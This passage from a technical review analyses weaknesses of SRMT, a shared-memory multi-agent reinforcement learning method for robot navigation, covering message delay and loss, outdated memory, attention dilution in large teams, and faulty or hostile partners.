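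$$\Delta = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid x, m^{\text{timely}})\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot \mid x, m^{\text{late}})\big),$$

where $x$ is everything else that the agent knows. If B would enter the corridor with probability 0.1 on a current vector and 0.9 on an outdated one, the gap is $0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. If both vectors lead to the same choice, it is 0. Gao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward lost to delay that depends on this gap, but the limit is loose. For one such mistake at the start of SRMT's corridor task, it allows a loss of 66, although reaching the goal is worth only 1.

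One remedy for delayed messages is for the sender to predict its own observations for the next few steps and include the forecast in its message. When three components of the method were removed in turn, removing the forecast hurt performance most. Forecasts helped up to five steps ahead, the longest possible delay, but performance fell with longer forecasts, probably because prediction errors build up.

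Sagirova and colleagues report that SRMT won only 14 per cent of games on the same StarCraft map, even with no delay beyond its usual one step. It won 64 per cent on another map that Gao and colleagues call communication-sensitive, and about 90 per cent on the other two maps tested. The two papers may differ in training length and other settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, SRMT did worst on the maps where agents most need to share information.

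Lost vectors become routine in large teams. If each transmission fails independently one per cent of the time, an agent in a team of 64 misses at least one of its teammates' 63 vectors on 47 per cent of steps. *s$^3$* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, points out that in a team of $N$ agents an inbox can be in $2^{N-1}$ states, depending on which teammates have reported. For 64 agents, that is about nine billion billion states, too many for an agent to memorise a response to each, so agents need a general rule for handling missing messages.

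Irregular connections may be harder to handle than slow ones. *CALF* (2026) trained controllers to balance a pole and then ran them over a poor Wi-Fi link. Controllers trained with delay alone scored 218, compared with 315 for random extra delays, 308 for lost packets, and 378 for the full network model. The task involved a single agent, but if the result carries over to teams, SRMT's constant one-step delay in training is poor preparation for a real network.

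Several remedies need no new training algorithm:

- *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cut up to 60 per cent of the links between pairs of agents for several steps at a time, and its method still performed strongly.
- Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, add a module to already trained policies that estimates the current state from late measurements.
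- *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) adds a similar predictor to each agent. In StarCraft battles, it kept 92.1 per cent of ideal performance when 90 per cent of packets were lost.

A predictor could in principle estimate missing SRMT vectors too, but how well it would work is unknown because the numbers in a slot have no fixed meaning and may jump when an agent receives a new goal. Prediction also can't correct errors in what an agent writes. If a robot is in the first cell of a corridor but its position estimate puts it outside, it may write that the corridor is free, and other robots would receive that false report even if the communication network worked perfectly.

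### Old content that nobody replaces

A memory can also fail by keeping information for too long. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested this with single agents in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. Their Endless T-Maze joins several T-mazes together and gives the agent a new hint to turn left or right at the start of each corridor, which makes the old hint useless. The agent only has to remember the hint when there is one corridor, but must replace it each time when there are more. It succeeds only if every turn is correct.

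The table shows success rates for corridors of random length up to ten cells, averaged over ten runs.

| Type of memory | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 5 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, with learned forget gates | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| FFM, whose entries fade at set rates | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SHM, which adjusts the strength of its entries | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| GTrXL, a transformer that stores past states | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
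| Guessing at each turn | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

FFM is the clearest case of failing to update memory. It remembered one hint perfectly but never succeeded when the hints changed, although it did much better when all corridors had the same length. The transformer's scores are weaker evidence about updating, because the model performed close to chance even with one corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards made the transformer hard to train.

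The LSTM's success has been attributed to its gates, which let the network learn when to discard an entry. In a comparison of recurrent networks, one without gates succeeded in far fewer settings. In a second environment, where an agent had to track coloured cubes that jumped to new places, every method, gated or not, scored zero once the agent had to update its map.

SRMT has no forget gate. Its residual connections carry the old memory vector forward, so the memory head, a single dense layer, has to remove outdated information. When Sagirova and colleagues removed the memory head, the cooperative success rate in the corridor fell from 1.0 to 0 under two reward functions and from 0.8 to 0.2 under the third. This shows that the layer is essential, but removing it may do other damage besides preventing updates.

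In principle, outdated content is worse in a shared memory than in a private one. If A leaves the corridor but its slot still holds the vector for "inside", every agent that reads the slot may wait unnecessarily. Even if B sees that the corridor is clear, it can't correct A's slot, because only A writes there. In MD-MADDPG, by contrast, any agent can overwrite an outdated entry. A T-maze in which the stationary agent's hint changes during the episode would test whether SRMT agents replace old content in time.

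### Too many slots

In the earlier attention example, B's slot scored 2 and every other slot 0, and B's weight shrank as the team grew. To keep a weight of $w$ among $n$ slots, B's score must be

$$s = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

| Slots | B's weight if it scores 2 | Score needed for a weight of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 6.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | 8.9 |

The score needed grows slowly with team size, so a network can learn to pick out one slot among many, but it can fail to do so if the team grows after training. A network that learned a score of 6.1 with 64 agents would give B a weight of only 0.31 in a team of 1,024, and the remaining 0.69 would go to robots that have nothing to do with A's corridor.

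This is an arithmetic argument, and Sagirova and colleagues don't report attention weights that would show whether the effect occurs. They report that SRMT's throughput rises with the number of agents on large maps. But more agents usually reach more goals even if they ignore one another's memories, so the increase doesn't show that agents still read the shared memory effectively.

Evidence from other learned teams is mixed. MD-MADDPG, which did badly on navigation with six agents and limited sight, was the best of five methods with five agents. This sudden drop looks more like one failed training run than gradual crowding. Patil and colleagues trained agents in teams of four on two navigation tasks, and the agents kept working without retraining in teams of two to eight. In the extended XOR game, however, agents trained as a pair with three possible actions scored zero when a third agent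 joined, below the 22 per cent that random choices would give.

*SCoUT* (2026) notes that researchers have typically demonstrated learned communication with 10 to 100 agents. *MAST* (2025) warns that attention over the whole team may make it harder to move from small teams to larger ones. It lets each agent attend only to others within a set distance. LC-MAPF's limit of 13 messages per round serves the same purpose.

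Limiting each SRMT agent to the memory slots of agents within five cells would remove most irrelevant slots, but it would also discard the information that makes shared memory useful in long corridors. An agent at the mouth of a 30-cell corridor needs to know about a partner near the far end. Limiting slots by the length of the route between agents would not help, because the partner is just as far away by that measure. The designer would have to choose slots by relevance, for example by whether two agents' planned paths cross.

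### Unfamiliar and faulty partners

A new robot running the same SRMT network can join a team by adding a slot to the shared memory. A robot from a separate training run cannot join this way, because its vectors encode information differently. Wittner describes one remedy from learned communication, which is to train agents to send messages closer to natural language so that they can work with new agents, or even with people, without further training.

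SRMT would need a similar training target for its vectors, such as a description of the agent's position and next move. That would fix part of the message format in advance, which SRMT was designed to avoid. Each vector is also the agent's own memory, so the designer would probably have to reserve some of its numbers for the common language and leave the rest free.

A faulty or hostile partner could do more damage. In SRMT's equations, the network normalizes the reader's vectors before cross-attention but not the slots. If a robot multiplies its slot by ten, the slot's attention scores also grow tenfold. Among 64 slots, a slot that scores 2 while the others score 0 has a weight of 0.10. At a score of 20, it takes nearly all the weight, so any agent whose query matches it even slightly receives almost nothing from the other 62 teammates. Normalizing the slots as well would prevent this, but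 it would remove any information that the network stores in their size.

Rescaling can't stop a vector that looks normal but is false. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* describes a module that compares each packet with the sender's predicted behaviour and with packets from other teammates, and screens out those that don't fit. The module withstood several types of manipulation in StarCraft. SRMT has no such check, and its agents never encounter false vectors in training, so they have no reason to learn to discount them. If a broken robot's slot keeps indicating that the corridor is occupied, B may wait at the entrance until the episode ends, whereas an agent with private memory would have gone in.
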